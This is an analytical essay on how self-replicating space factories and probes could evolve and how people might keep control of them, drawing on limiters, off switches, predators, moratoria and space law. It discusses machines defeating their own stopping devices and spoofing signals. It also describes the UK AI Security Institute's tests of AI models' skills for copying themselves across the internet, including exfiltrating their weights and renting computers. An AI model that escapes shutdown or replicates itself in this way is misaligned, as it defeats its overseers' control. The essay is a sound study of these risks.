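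Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make a more detailed case for stable aims in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), an essay on how long advanced AI could preserve a set of values. A machine with an aim has a reason to keep it, because a successor with other aims would be less likely to achieve it. Unlike people, a digital machine can also store its aims in many copies, correct errors in them, and restore an earlier version of itself to judge whether its successors still act as it intended. They argue that institutions run by such machines could faithfully pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

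They claim that this would be feasible, but not every builder would necessarily do it. Error correction would also preserve good and bad goals equally, including any mistake the builders of the first probe make in specifying its goals.

Stable aims would nevertheless strengthen one of the plans discussed earlier, in which probes first spread as fast as they can and then serve their builders. With five stored copies and regular repairs, the instruction to change purpose could survive until the spreading ends without help from selection. A probe that understood and agreed with the instruction would have a further reason to keep it.

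Dan Hendrycks's 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* takes the opposite view, that competition will favour selfish AI systems whatever their designers intend. In his argument, variation can come from many developers building different systems, and successful traits can spread by imitation, so selection does not depend on copying errors. Error correction would not stop either process, just as it would not prevent selection among the ten companies on the Moon. A lineage of machines that preserves its aims perfectly can still lose to a lineage with different aims.

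In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that Hendrycks treats all selection as alike. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more. Wolves evolved to look after themselves, but people bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and developers who choose among AI systems are acting as breeders. Even in a ruthless market, the systems that spread will be those that customers want, and customers may well want docile ones. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks, however, that AI systems could be very dangerous if they went feral, reproducing on their own and competing without human supervision.

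The disagreement over self-replicating machines therefore depends largely on how far the machines are from their owners. A lunar factory is like a domestic animal if its owners inspect every copy. A probe around another star is like a feral animal once it starts to reproduce, because its builders are too far away to control which copies reproduce, however carefully they selected its ancestors.

Wiley's brilliant probe could examine each of its offspring and dismantle any whose aims differed from the original ones. But if the parent's own aims have already changed, it will accept offspring that share the change. Machines from different branches of the lineage would therefore have to inspect one another. They could do this often on the Moon or in the asteroid belt, but probes that travel outward in different directions may never meet again.

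## Could people keep control of machines that have begun to vary?

The NASA team allowed for the possibility that the machines would change. It proposed several limiters, which are built-in devices that stop or slow a replicator's copying. It also proposed measures that people could take from outside. A fault such as a broken motor tends to die out because the factory makes fewer copies, but a factory with a broken limiter keeps copying after the others have stopped, as do any offspring that inherit the fault.

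Let B be the number of copies that the machines make, and u the chance, per copy, that the limiter fails in a way that offspring inherit. The expected number of escapes is

E = B × u

and the chance of at least one escape is 1 − e^(−E). With three expected escapes, that chance is 95 per cent.

| Machines descended from one seed | Escapes if the limiter fails once in a billion copies | Escapes if it fails once in a trillion |
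|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million | 0.0016 | 0.0000016 |
| 3 billion (factories covering the Moon) | 3 | 0.003 |
| 2.4 × 10¹⁶ (factories using up the asteroid belt) | 24 million | 24,000 |

Better equipment can make things worse if its owners trust it too much. Suppose engineers make a limiter a hundred times more reliable, and its owners respond by building a thousand times as many machines. By the formula, the expected number of escapes rises tenfold. Ellery and Eiben call partial control more dangerous than no control because it gives an illusion of control, but that is too strong as a general rule.

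### Counting generations

The NASA team's simplest limiter is a countdown. The seed's instructions permit a fixed number of generations, each generation crosses one off, and the last copies cannot copy themselves. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) describes how to do this in hardware. Each machine keeps its instructions in a magnetic memory with a tail of blank cells. Before each round of copying, it removes one cell from its tail and gives its offspring tails of the same shortened length. When the tail is gone, copying cannot start. If every machine builds two offspring in each round, a tail of 13 cells allows 3¹³ machines, or about 1.6 million.

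Ellery's model is the telomere, a stretch of repeated DNA at the end of a chromosome that gets shorter when a human cell divides. After about 50 divisions, the cell stops dividing. Most cancers escape this limit by producing telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, while 10 to 15 per cent lengthen them in another way. When treatment blocks telomerase, a tumour that relies on it can switch to the other method. Selection can therefore overcome such a countdown in living cells.

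The second counter that a machine needs to build two offspring per round would be a weak point. If it sticks, the machine can keep building copies in the same round, each with the same number of generations left. Ellery would therefore store a computer virus in the machine that a third copy would set off. The virus would change the machine's control circuits so that they could only report their own settings. He decided against severing the connections because tiny metal whiskers can grow across a gap.

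If each machine were limited to one offspring per round, it would not need the second counter. The population would then take about 21 rounds instead of 13 to reach the same size. But if a machine builds its copies one after another, and a round with two copies ends only when both are finished, those 21 rounds take less time than the 13.

Ordinary wear cannot replace a counter that limits replication. Freitas and Merkle expect a replicator to age or suffer damage after some finite number of copies. But if each machine makes two copies and then breaks down, the population still doubles every generation.

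Selection does not act on a broken counter while the countdown is running, because machines with working counters copy themselves just as fast. Faults can therefore build up unnoticed. Suppose a machine has three counters, all three must permit a copy, and each fails once in 10,000 copies. The chance that all three fail during the same copy is one in a trillion. But a line of descent can lose its counters in different generations, which makes the loss of all three over 13 generations up to 13³, or about 2,200, times more likely. The machine could prevent this by comparing its counters before each copy and stopping if they disagreed.

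When the countdown ends, an escaped lineage should be easy to spot, because no other machines will still be copying themselves. The machines' owners would have to act quickly, since the lineage could match the whole planned population in only 13 more generations.

### Cutting off power and supplies

The NASA team also proposed a special radio channel through which people on Earth could cut the power to one factory, a group of factories or all of them. It expected this to be fairly easy because a factory generates its power in one place and then distributes it, whereas an animal releases energy in each of its cells.

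In *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems*, the NASA engineer von Tiesenhausen (1982) describes a central solar power station that supplies a field of factories by cable or microwave. Switching off the station would stop every factory that depended on it, including any that did not respond to radio commands. But each factory in his plan also contributes parts to the station, so a mutant that kept those parts might build its own power supply.

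A remote off switch creates little selection until somebody uses it. Then the machines that ignore it are the only ones still running, and they have the site to themselves. Regular tests would help. The owners could shut everything down for one day a year and scrap any machine that keeps working. Any machines they missed would gain only one extra day of growth a year. If their lineage doubled every year, it would take 365 years to double its numbers relative to the others.

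Control also depends on what happens when a receiver breaks. If machines run until they receive an order to stop, any machine with a broken receiver will keep running. If they run only while they receive a signal from Earth, a broken receiver stops the machine, and it escapes control only if a more specific fault makes it act as though the signal were still arriving. But with this design, a failed transmitter on Earth would stop every machine.

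Distance would be a much smaller obstacle to control in the asteroid belt than around another star. A radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between 14 and 31 minutes to reach an asteroid at 2.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, depending on where the two are in their orbits. The Sun can also block the signal for about a week when it comes between them. If the machines double every year, their number grows by less than 0.01 per cent in the time a report takes to reach the Earth and an answer takes to return. Ten light years away, that exchange would take 20 years, long enough for the same machines to double 20 times and become about a million times as numerous, if they had the room.

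An order sent from home at the speed of light would catch up with the probes, but it could take centuries. If the probes' outer edge is 1,000 light years from home when the order is sent, and advances at a twentieth of the speed of light, the order reaches it 1,053 years later. By then, some probes may no longer have a working receiver, and people at home may not remember why the order was sent.

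Ellery and Eiben would also control their lunar machine through its supplies. Salt is scarce on the Moon, so they would ship it from Earth. Without it, the machine could not make glass, silicone, several of its chemicals or the magnets for its motors. They would use a depot at the lunar south pole to control its supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from meteorites. The salt restriction would not work on Mars, and Ellery accepts that neither restriction would work for an interstellar probe.

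Withholding salt has an advantage over sending a stop command, because a mutation cannot create sodium. If each new 100-ton factory needs 100 kilograms of salt and Earth sends ten tons a year, machines with no other source can build at most a hundred new factories a year. Selection would still favour machines that used less salt, recycled it better or stored it before the shipments stopped. A salt shortage would also encourage predation, as a shortage of microelectronics would.

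Ellery and Eiben warn that supply depots would become traffic bottlenecks as the population grew. At the same 100 kilograms of salt per factory, doubling a population of 524,288 factories would take about 52,000 tons. Owners who wanted fast growth would be tempted to find a local source and give up this means of control.

### Infertility in a crowd

The NASA team thought that people might lose direct control of smaller machines, weighing between 100 kilograms and ten tons, once a large population had built up. It looked to ecology for other ways to control them, such as making machines respond to crowding by becoming infertile, shutting down or reporting to a central facility for dismantling.

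Many kinds of healthy animal cells grown in a dish also stop dividing once they have covered the surface, while cancer cells often keep going and pile up. The team compared machines that report for dismantling to lemmings, but lemmings do not march to their deaths to relieve overcrowding. Selection would work against such behaviour, because lemmings that stayed at home would leave more young.

Suppose that factories stop copying themselves once 1.5 billion of them cover half of the Moon. A mutant lineage without this limit has no competition for the other half, and if it doubles every year, it fills that half in about 31 years. The factories with the limit still detect crowding, so they do not replace those that wear out. If machines last 20 years on average, the number with the limit halves every 14 years until none are left. Selection therefore constantly works against the limit once the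 ground is crowded.

Even before a mutant appears, 1.5 billion factories that each last 20 years must build 75 million replacements a year to maintain their numbers. If the limiter fails once in a billion copies, an escape should occur about every 13 years. A countdown avoids this risk because copying eventually stops, but then nothing replaces the machines that wear out.

A machine could also gain an advantage by stopping others from copying themselves. If factories estimate crowding from their neighbours' radio signals, one factory could send many false signals to stop its neighbours from copying, then take the vacant ground. Direct measurements of the free ground would be harder to fake.

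The team suggested that crowded machines might fight or cannibalise one another. That would reduce their numbers, but every machine would need the equipment and instructions for predation, and a fault in the test for crowding could trigger attacks at any time.

### Predators built to cull

Another suggestion was to build predators, much as wardens introduce predatory animals to a national park. Some would attack only one kind of machine. Others would dismantle any foreign machine, stockpile its parts and record the information it carried. The team argued that a supply of predators that grows by the same number each year could hold back prey that multiply exponentially, provided that destroying a machine is much faster than building one.

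This is correct if each predator kills in proportion to the number of prey, as in the Lotka-Volterra model. If the prey would double every year without predators (a growth rate r of 0.69) and each predator destroys 1 per cent of them a year (a kill rate a of 0.01), the prey decline once there are more than r/a, or 69, predators. If a factory delivers ten predators a year, the prey increase 11-fold over about seven years, then fall back to their original number after 14. The starting number of prey doesn't affect these results.

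But with a billion prey, each predator would have to destroy ten million machines a year. A real predator reaches a limit, because it needs time to take each machine apart. If each of P predators can dismantle at most k machines a year, they can hold back at most

N = kP/r

prey. A hundred predators that dismantle one machine a day each destroy 36,500 a year, so they can hold about 53,000 machines that double yearly, and no more. If there are 60,000 when the predators arrive, there will be more than seven million ten years later.

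Adding predators at a steady rate lets the owners eliminate a larger population, but there is still a limit. If they start with a hundred predators and add another hundred every year, they can eliminate a population that starts below about 129,000. A population that starts at 150,000 passes 22 million after ten years, even though there are 1,100 predators by then. The team's claim therefore holds only if the owners act early or already have enough predators.

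Large factories would be much harder to cull. If a predator takes 50 days to capture and dismantle each one, a hundred predators can keep only about 1,000 factories in check. Keeping half a million in check would take about 47,500 predators.

Human inspectors face the same limit. If escaped machines double every year, people have to find and stop more than half of them each year, before they copy themselves, to shrink the population. People could do this easily with ten machines, but it may be impossible with ten million.

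Culling also selects for prey that predators fail to recognise or catch. If predators hold a population at 53,000, a single mutant that they ignore can match that number after doubling every year for 16 years. Mutants can easily escape a predator that recognises only one design, but a predator that attacks every foreign machine would also threaten other owners' property.

Owners could let the predators copy themselves to keep pace with the prey, but then the predators would evolve too. Something similar happened in Australia, where scientists released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, milder strains had become common because a rabbit that lived longer spread the virus for longer. The rabbits were also evolving resistance. Machine predators might also turn to mining, and could then replace the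 population they were built to control.

### Could a machine become impossible to switch off?

A broken receiver frees a machine by accident. The NASA team also asked whether a machine might free itself deliberately. It asked whether designers could build in a stopping device that people can always use and the machine can never get around, and how simple a machine could be and still find and defeat such a device. The team reached no firm conclusion. It thought the machine would need several advanced abilities, including some power to examine and change itself, but did not know whether these would be enough.

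Control is difficult to design because a factory far from Earth needs some of the same abilities to repair itself that it could use to escape. Von Tiesenhausen proposed confining general intelligence to the highest level of a field of factories and denying it access to the automatic systems that keep them running. The seed would also keep the master program for the whole field and give its copies only the instructions they needed. This should make ordinary factories less able to plan an escape, but it would make protecting the seed more important. He left open how often and at what points people should intervene.

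People might also be unable to use an off switch that worked perfectly. The NASA team asked whether society could have unplugged all its computers even in 1980. If lunar factories supplied much of the Earth's electricity, their owners might hesitate to shut them all down when only a few had begun to go wrong.

### Should a mutant stop itself?

*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* advises against making a machine shut down when it stops recognising its relatives, although designers might want this because such a machine could become a predator. Chen, Ni and Ong consider a "kill" code that stops a new probe from gathering material if it has changed too much to count as "self". They worry that linking recognition to gathering would make one mutation more likely to damage both. A mutant that could no longer mine might then live only on the original probes.

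The two populations would then go through cycles or settle at a balance. Chen, Ni and Ong prefer predators that can mine, even though such predators replace the original probes, because exponential growth is "the wanted behavior". They therefore advise leaving mining and recognition independent and adding no kill code.

Someone who wanted to limit the machines could use the same model to argue the opposite, that a faulty kill code could protect the original design and stop the total from growing. In one example, a predator that cannot mine also breaks down very quickly, as it might if a kill code partly worked. The populations settle at about 47,600 original probes and two predators, in the model's units. If predators broke down at a thousandth of that rate, there would be only about 48 original probes.

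Linking a machine's kill code to its ability to recognise others is plausibly dangerous because one mutation could affect both, but the paper does not estimate how often this would happen. Engineers could avoid the link by basing the kill code on a separate check of the machine's own instructions. Selection would still favour any lineage that lost the code and could keep copying itself.

### A moratorium

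People could avoid all these problems by agreeing not to build self-replicating machines. Sagan and Newman thought that cautious civilisations would refrain, and others have suggested that the danger would lead to a moratorium. Forgan objects that this treats a civilisation as if it had one will. Once the technology is advanced enough, a few individuals could build the machines illegally, so a moratorium would have to be unanimous.

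The chance that every builder keeps the agreement falls quickly as the number of builders grows. If each of a hundred independent builders has a 99 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is 37 per cent. For 10,000 builders, it is less than one in 10⁴³. Nicholson and Forgan likewise conclude that fear of mutation would not stop every civilisation from building probes.

Some would also have strong reasons to break the agreement. Ellery thinks the machines are too economically useful for people to give up. In his paper on technosignatures, he adds that the first civilisation to spread through the galaxy would face no competition for the galaxy's resources, and that civilisations afraid of one another would want probes to gather military intelligence.

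However, a builder might accept limits without any agreement. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016), Kowald's paper on accumulating errors, argues that designers would value fast copying more than endless copying. They would build probes that could make enough copies to meet the designers' needs, and each civilisation would have a small sphere of probes around it. This would work for builders with modest aims, but it would not restrain anyone who wants the whole galaxy.

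Forgan's objection is strongest when applied to many civilisations that cannot watch one another. On Earth, a government could probably detect preparations to launch a 100-ton seed and refuse permission. An agreement among the few countries with large rockets could delay the first seed for a long time, even if not forever.

### What space law requires

In *The Interstellar Ethics of Self-Replicating Probes*, Cooper (2014) argues that people must take responsibility for what such probes do. Space law already gives governments much of this responsibility. More than 110 countries have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes each of them responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. Companies need "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate government.

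A government could supervise a lunar factory by requiring a countdown, regular shutdown tests and reports on every copy. It could not continuously supervise a probe a hundred light years away. Read strictly, the treaty would therefore bar the government from ever authorising such a probe, but it does not specify how close supervision must be.

The treaty also leaves it unclear who would answer for later generations. A country keeps jurisdiction over an object it launches and registers, and landing or building an object on another world does not change who owns it. But nobody would have launched the tenth-generation descendant of a lunar seed. A lawyer could argue either that it is not a "space object" or that it is the product of one. The first reading would let owners disown the machines most likely to have changed, so courts would have good reason to prefer the second.

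Liability depends on where the damage happens. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for damage that its space object causes on the Earth's surface, whether or not anyone was at fault. If one factory dismantles another on the Moon, the state must pay only if it, or somebody it is responsible for, was at fault. The victim might find it hard to prove that a mutation ten generations after launch was anyone's fault. Fault would be easier to prove if the builders had failed to install a limiter.

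The Outer Space Treaty also forbids countries to appropriate the Moon or any other celestial body by any means, including claims of sovereignty, use or occupation. Factories that covered the Moon would occupy it in practice even if no country claimed it. Another article requires countries to consult others before an activity they have reason to believe could cause harmful interference, and deploying a self-replicating factory would surely qualify.

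Laws on resources are more permissive. The United States (2015), Luxembourg (2017), the United Arab Emirates (2019) and Japan (2021) passed laws that let companies own resources they extract in space. The Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. About sixty countries had signed by the start of 2026, but China and Russia had not. The Moon Agreement of 1979 instead calls lunar resources the common heritage of mankind, but fewer than twenty countries belong to it. A United Nations working group is due to complete recommended principles on space resources in 2027.

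If companies own whatever they extract, those with the fastest machines gain the most property. A factory that turns soil into copies of itself would give its owner a growing share of the Moon's material, even if the owner never claimed the ground. The Accords also provide for safety zones, areas around an operation where others should coordinate with the operator to avoid interference. A zone can change with the operation and should end when the operation does, but a self-replicating factory might keep expanding and never finish.

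None of these treaties, resource laws or principles mentions self-replicating machines. However, the Foresight Institute's voluntary guidelines on nanotechnology, from around 2000, require that artificial replicators be unable to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A factory designed to copy itself using lunar soil and sunlight would break that rule.

### Workers that cannot copy themselves

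The surest way to keep control is to leave out the ability to copy. A central factory could build mining robots and solar-cell plants that cannot reproduce. A defect in one of these machines would not be passed on to others, and closing the factory would stop the production of new ones. Eiben has proposed a similar arrangement, called EvoSphere, for robots that are meant to evolve. Their designs could combine freely, but only one production centre could build them, and people could shut it down. Robots already built would keep working.

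Ellery and Eiben consider this the most aggressive safeguard and reject it as impractical for the Moon, because it gives up most of the benefit of exponential growth. As a compromise, owners could let factories copy themselves for a few generations and then stop. Von Tiesenhausen suggested that factories might then dismantle their copying equipment and use the parts for production, but he also wanted them to be able to convert part of the production plant back if they needed more copies. Owners concerned about escapes would do better to rule out this reconversion.

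The table shows how long factories of NASA's design, each making 100 tons of goods a year, would take to produce a million tons if they all stopped copying themselves once they reached a given number. It assumes that the limiter fails once in 10,000 copies and that no factory wears out.

| Factories when copying stops | Copies made | Expected escapes | Working years to produce a million tons |
|---|---|---|---|
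| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10,001 |
| 64 | 63 | 0.006 | 163 |
| 512 | 511 | 0.05 | 30 |
| 8,192 | 8,191 | 0.8 | 15 |

Increasing the number of factories from one to 512 saves nearly 10,000 years. Increasing it further to 8,192 saves only 15 more years and raises the expected number of escapes 16-fold. The owners could also inspect 512 factories one by one.

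## How far are existing machines from meeting these conditions?

No existing machine can build a second factory out of lunar soil, so nobody needs a limiter yet. To undergo selection as this argument describes, machines in space would have to make nearly all their parts from local material, power themselves, and assemble and repair their copies without people. They would also have to pass on altered instructions for many generations. By late 2026, engineers had made much more progress on some of these conditions than on others.

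### Turning soil into metal

Most tests use simulant, which is rock from Earth ground and mixed to resemble lunar soil. *From Early Concepts to Lunar Hypertelescopes* (2026) cites several studies that made building elements from it by microwave heating, 3D printing and sintering, which fuses the grains of a powder without fully melting them. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, describes interlocking paving pieces made with a laser. Ten small samples withstood an average pressure of 94 megapascals, about three times what ordinary concrete can bear, but their strength varied widely, with a standard deviation of 56 megapascals.

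Paving takes a lot of heat, which sunlight could supply. By Turyshev's figures, melting a layer five centimetres thick over 1,000 square metres takes 53 megawatt-hours, so a floor of that thickness under the NASA factory's 120-metre disc would take about 600. Perfect mirrors with a total area of 50 square metres could collect that much in a year of continuous sunlight.

Metals are harder to make. Turyshev reports experiments on Earth that used molten salt at 950°C to extract oxygen and a mixture of metals from simulant. The choice of alloys and any refining they might need remained unresolved. Ellery cites two 2024 papers that he co-wrote on extracting silica and alumina from a simulant of the lunar highlands and using an electric current to produce aluminium metal from the same source.

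Ellery's plan for a lunar machine links chemical steps into a loop. Hydrochloric acid breaks down anorthite, the main mineral of the lunar highlands, into silica, calcium chloride and aluminium chloride. Heating the aluminium chloride produces alumina and recovers three-quarters of the acid. The calcium chloride is melted, and an electric current passed through the melt removes the oxygen from the alumina. The remaining quarter of the chlorine stays in the calcium chloride, so each batch uses up some chlorine unless another reaction recovers it. This is one reason the machine would need salt from Earth.

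Ellery claims that adding material from asteroids would allow full closure. But this is still only a plan, and every reaction in it needs tanks, pumps, seals and electrodes that wear out. Turyshev warns that a factory could produce all its own bulk materials and still be unable to replace the machinery that makes them.

### Motors and computer chips

Mining robots, printers and assembly arms are all arrangements of electric motors under electronic control. Ellery, of Carleton University in Canada, therefore expects that a machine able to make motors and electronics from local material could make everything else. In 2022 he reported that his group had 3D-printed a working motor, although its coils were wound rather than printed and people still had to do some of the assembly. The group had also laid molten aluminium alloy directly onto silicone plastic, a step towards printing wires and insulation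 together. Ellery argues that the motor's materials could come from the Moon or asteroids, but his group had not yet built one from rock.

The work has taken longer than he hoped. In *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, an earlier interview with Space.com, he said he expected a fully functioning printed motor within a few months. He thought electronics would take much longer, and called making solid-state electronics "virtually impossible on the moon". Chip factories need extremely pure materials and machines that can draw patterns far too small to see.

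Ellery's alternative is the vacuum tube, which needs only tungsten, nickel, glass, a metal alloy for the wires and a few other materials. His group had not printed one by 2022. Tubes are also bulky. ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, had about 18,000 of them and weighed 27 tonnes, more than the entire 20-tonne factory module he proposes. He hopes to save space by using analogue circuits modelled on networks of nerve cells.

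MLI's *Electronics from Moondust* (2026), a repost of European Space Agency news from April 2026, describes the idea of turning lunar soil into printable circuits. Printed tracks could replace some wiring but would still have to connect to chips from Earth.

Chips are the hardest parts to replace, but a lunar factory would also have to import bearings, seals, sensors, power electronics, catalysts and precise measuring instruments until it could make them to the required standard. Turyshev models a plant that makes 100 tonnes of goods a year on site. Over ten years, it would cut the mass delivered from Earth from 1,000 tonnes to 419 tonnes, which includes the plant and its supplies. The 419-tonne figure is an estimate based on assumed performance, since nobody has built such a plant.

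### Power and speed

A factory must also build its own power supply, which has to deliver more energy over its life than it took to make. Ellery estimates that his 20-tonne module would need two megawatts, which would take a solar array 100 metres square. The arrays on the International Space Station generate roughly a tenth of that power. He prefers a nuclear reactor, built from lunar materials and fuelled with local thorium or uranium, because it would keep the factory running through the lunar night. But the factory would then have to copy a fuel-processing plant as well.

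A real factory's growth rate would depend on equipment that nobody has run on the Moon. Turyshev re-examines an earlier design for a 7.7-tonne starter set of lunar machinery that includes eight 3D printers. The table adds the time the set would take to print its own mass in parts.

| Assumption | Usable parts (tonnes a year) | Time to print its own mass |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 24.5 | 4 months |
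| Printers run at a fifth of the speed | 4.9 | 19 months |
| Power is available 40% of the time, not 70% | 14.0 | 7 months |
| A fifth of the output fails inspection | 19.6 | 5 months |
| All three problems | 2.2 | 41 months |

Wear could stop the growth altogether. If a plant makes a fraction u of its own mass in suitable machinery each year, puts a share β of that output into expansion, and loses a fraction δ of its machinery to wear, its growth rate is

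βu − δ

In the last row of the table, u is 0.29. If a tenth of the machinery wears out each year and all output goes into expansion, the plant doubles in about 3.6 years. If the owners take half the output, doubling takes 15 years, and if wear also rises to a fifth of the machinery each year, the plant shrinks. These figures are optimistic because they assume that every part of the machinery can be printed, whereas the original design relies on imported electronics at first.

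### Assembly and repair

Robots can already assemble copies of themselves if people supply the right modules. *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (Zyga, 2007) describes Molecubes, which Victor Zykov and colleagues built at Cornell University. Each is a 10-centimetre, 625-gram cube with a motor that swivels one half against the other. A robot made of several joined cubes picked up new cubes from a dispenser and assembled them into a copy of itself. In simulation, an evolutionary search found three flat designs that could build complete replicas.

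People made the motor in every Molecubes cube, so the robots copied only the arrangement of their parts. Zykov argued that self-replication is a matter of degree, and that a machine should score lower the more help it needs from its surroundings. By that measure, Molecubes would rank far below a self-replicating factory that starts with soil.

Later robots have used ready-made units to assemble larger structures or rebuild themselves. In NASA's ARMADAS project, three robots on Earth assembled a metre-scale structure from repeated units in about 100 hours of operation over several weeks. Columbia University's Truss Links could absorb other links into their bodies, but people operated them.

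Robots in space already do some repairs. Operators on the ground use Dextre, a robot on the International Space Station, to replace batteries that weigh about 100 kilograms. But Turyshev cites no demonstration that a fleet of robots in orbit can maintain itself. He suggests a test in which two robots must restore each other after a fault, even if they lose contact with people.

Remote control would become impractical as the number of machines grew. Even the short signal delay to the Moon means that robots must manage delicate contact themselves, though people can still help with occasional problems. If 100 robots each need half an hour of help a day, operators must provide 50 hours of help daily. After ten doublings, 102,400 robots would need 6,400 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

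### Programs that copy themselves

AI systems have come much closer to copying themselves than factories have. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes tests of the skills an AI model would need to spread across the internet. These skills include obtaining the file of numbers that defines the model, passing identity checks, renting a computer, installing a copy there and keeping it running. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on a set of 11 tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

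The institute ran the tests in sealed-off computer systems, often with imitations of real services such as payment processors. The models were better at getting money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping access. The institute thought at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete many steps in a row without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would pass all four 13 per cent of the time.

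The UK AI Security Institute designed the tests mainly to show when a model could not replicate. A model that fails an essential task probably cannot copy itself, but one that passes every task separately might still fail to combine them. At the time, the institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. AI has advanced quickly since those tests, so newer models can probably do more than the scores indicate.

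Even a program that fully succeeded in copying itself would not be building a machine out of rock. Copying a program onto a rented computer takes minutes or hours because people have already mined the metals, made the chips, built the data centre and connected the power. The program copies only its instructions, so the number of copies can never exceed what existing computers can hold, and the owner of a computer can switch it off. In these respects, the program is like a parasite, even if it pays for the computers it uses. *The Next Evolution* explains that a replicator can be simpler if its environment provides more of what it needs, but that it can then copy itself in fewer places.

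These advances could still matter in space if AI systems learned to run factories. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that an industry run mostly by machines becomes technically conceivable once AI can plan, operate robots and manage supply chains at least as well as human experts. Ellery doubts that language models are suited to such work, because they do not learn by sensing and moving through the physical world.

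### Inheritance over many generations

Passing on altered instructions is the easiest condition to meet, since computers already do this whenever they copy an edited file. Ellery expects engineers to broadcast new designs to machines already in space, which could then build improved offspring.

Among physical machines, the RepRap 3D printer partly meets these conditions. It can print many of its own plastic parts, and Ellery's *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* treats it as a step towards a machine that can build anything. Its users buy the motors and electronics, assemble the printers and share altered design files. Changes can therefore pass from one generation of printers to the next, but people choose which designs to build, as breeders choose which animals to mate.

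A lineage of factories would also need very reliable assembly. Turyshev considers a structure with 4,000 essential connections, each with a one in 10,000 chance of an undetected serious defect. The chance that all of them are sound is 67 per cent. If a factory had as many essential connections and the same defect rate, about a third of its copies would fail. The lineage could still survive, since each factory could make several copies, but it would grow more slowly. If every working factory made one copy per generation and kept working, the population would multiply by 1.67 each generation instead of doubling.

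### Plans announced in 2026

Elon Musk has made the most prominent recent claims about self-replicating machines. In February 2026, when his rocket company SpaceX announced that it was buying his AI company xAI, he set out a plan for industry on the Moon. He also claimed that month that Optimus, the humanoid robot made by his car company Tesla, would become the first von Neumann machine, according to The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026). In June, he spoke of self-replicating spacecraft.

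In August, Elon Musk told SpaceX's investors about plans to build satellite factories on the moon (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*). Space.com's *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon* quotes him as saying, "It's going to happen." The factories would make AI satellites, and electromagnetic launchers would throw them into space.

The hardware was much less advanced. Infobae's *El video que hace real el sueño de Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in October SpaceX was still testing Starship, the rocket that would carry the equipment, and that Musk had not specified which robots would do the work. Tesla had stopped making two car models to free factory space for Optimus and a driverless taxi. A factory that makes satellites replicates itself only if it also makes factories. An Optimus that assembled another Optimus from delivered parts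 would be doing what Molecubes did, with far more complicated parts.

Space agencies were testing narrower abilities. In July 2026, the European Space Agency retrieved a fourth metal sample from its 180-kilogram printer on the space station. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) notes that such printers have used material launched from Earth. It also describes plans by DARPA, the American military research agency, to harden composite materials and assemble large structures in orbit. Ellery's research centre at Carleton, CESER, has the more ambitious stated aim of creating self-replicating machines, starting with machines to industrialise the Moon.

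### When might machines reach closure?

Ellery called self-replicating probes "imminent" in 2022, and in 2025 he still described self-replication as a near-term capability. He bases this view on progress with motors, electronics and chemical processing. Even if those are the right things to work on, it is hard to estimate from a printed motor how long it will take to make thousands of different parts reliably from soil.

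Turyshev expects progress to be slower. He thinks pilot plants for local resources are credible within 10 to 20 years with sustained investment, but he expects broad industrial renewal to take several more decades, which suggests the 2050s at the earliest. His main reason is that a factory has to replace every essential kind of equipment, and a surplus of steel cannot make up for a missing sensor. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* likewise predicts that machines will depend on Earth for most of their industrial build-up, because high-precision supply chains would be slow to close.

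Musk suggested in early 2026 that Tesla might have a large factory on the Moon in about 20 years. auto motor und sport's *Elon Musk möchte Teslas auf dem Mond bauen* calls this a vision rather than a concrete plan, and considers the date extremely optimistic because problems of transport, energy, maintenance and finance remain unsolved.

Turyshev's estimate seems more plausible than Ellery's because it allows time to test whole systems. Better AI could shorten the design work, but engineers would still need years of testing to find out whether a bearing lasts that long in lunar dust.

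Selection could begin without full closure, among factories that made 99.9 per cent of their own mass but still relied on Earth for chips.
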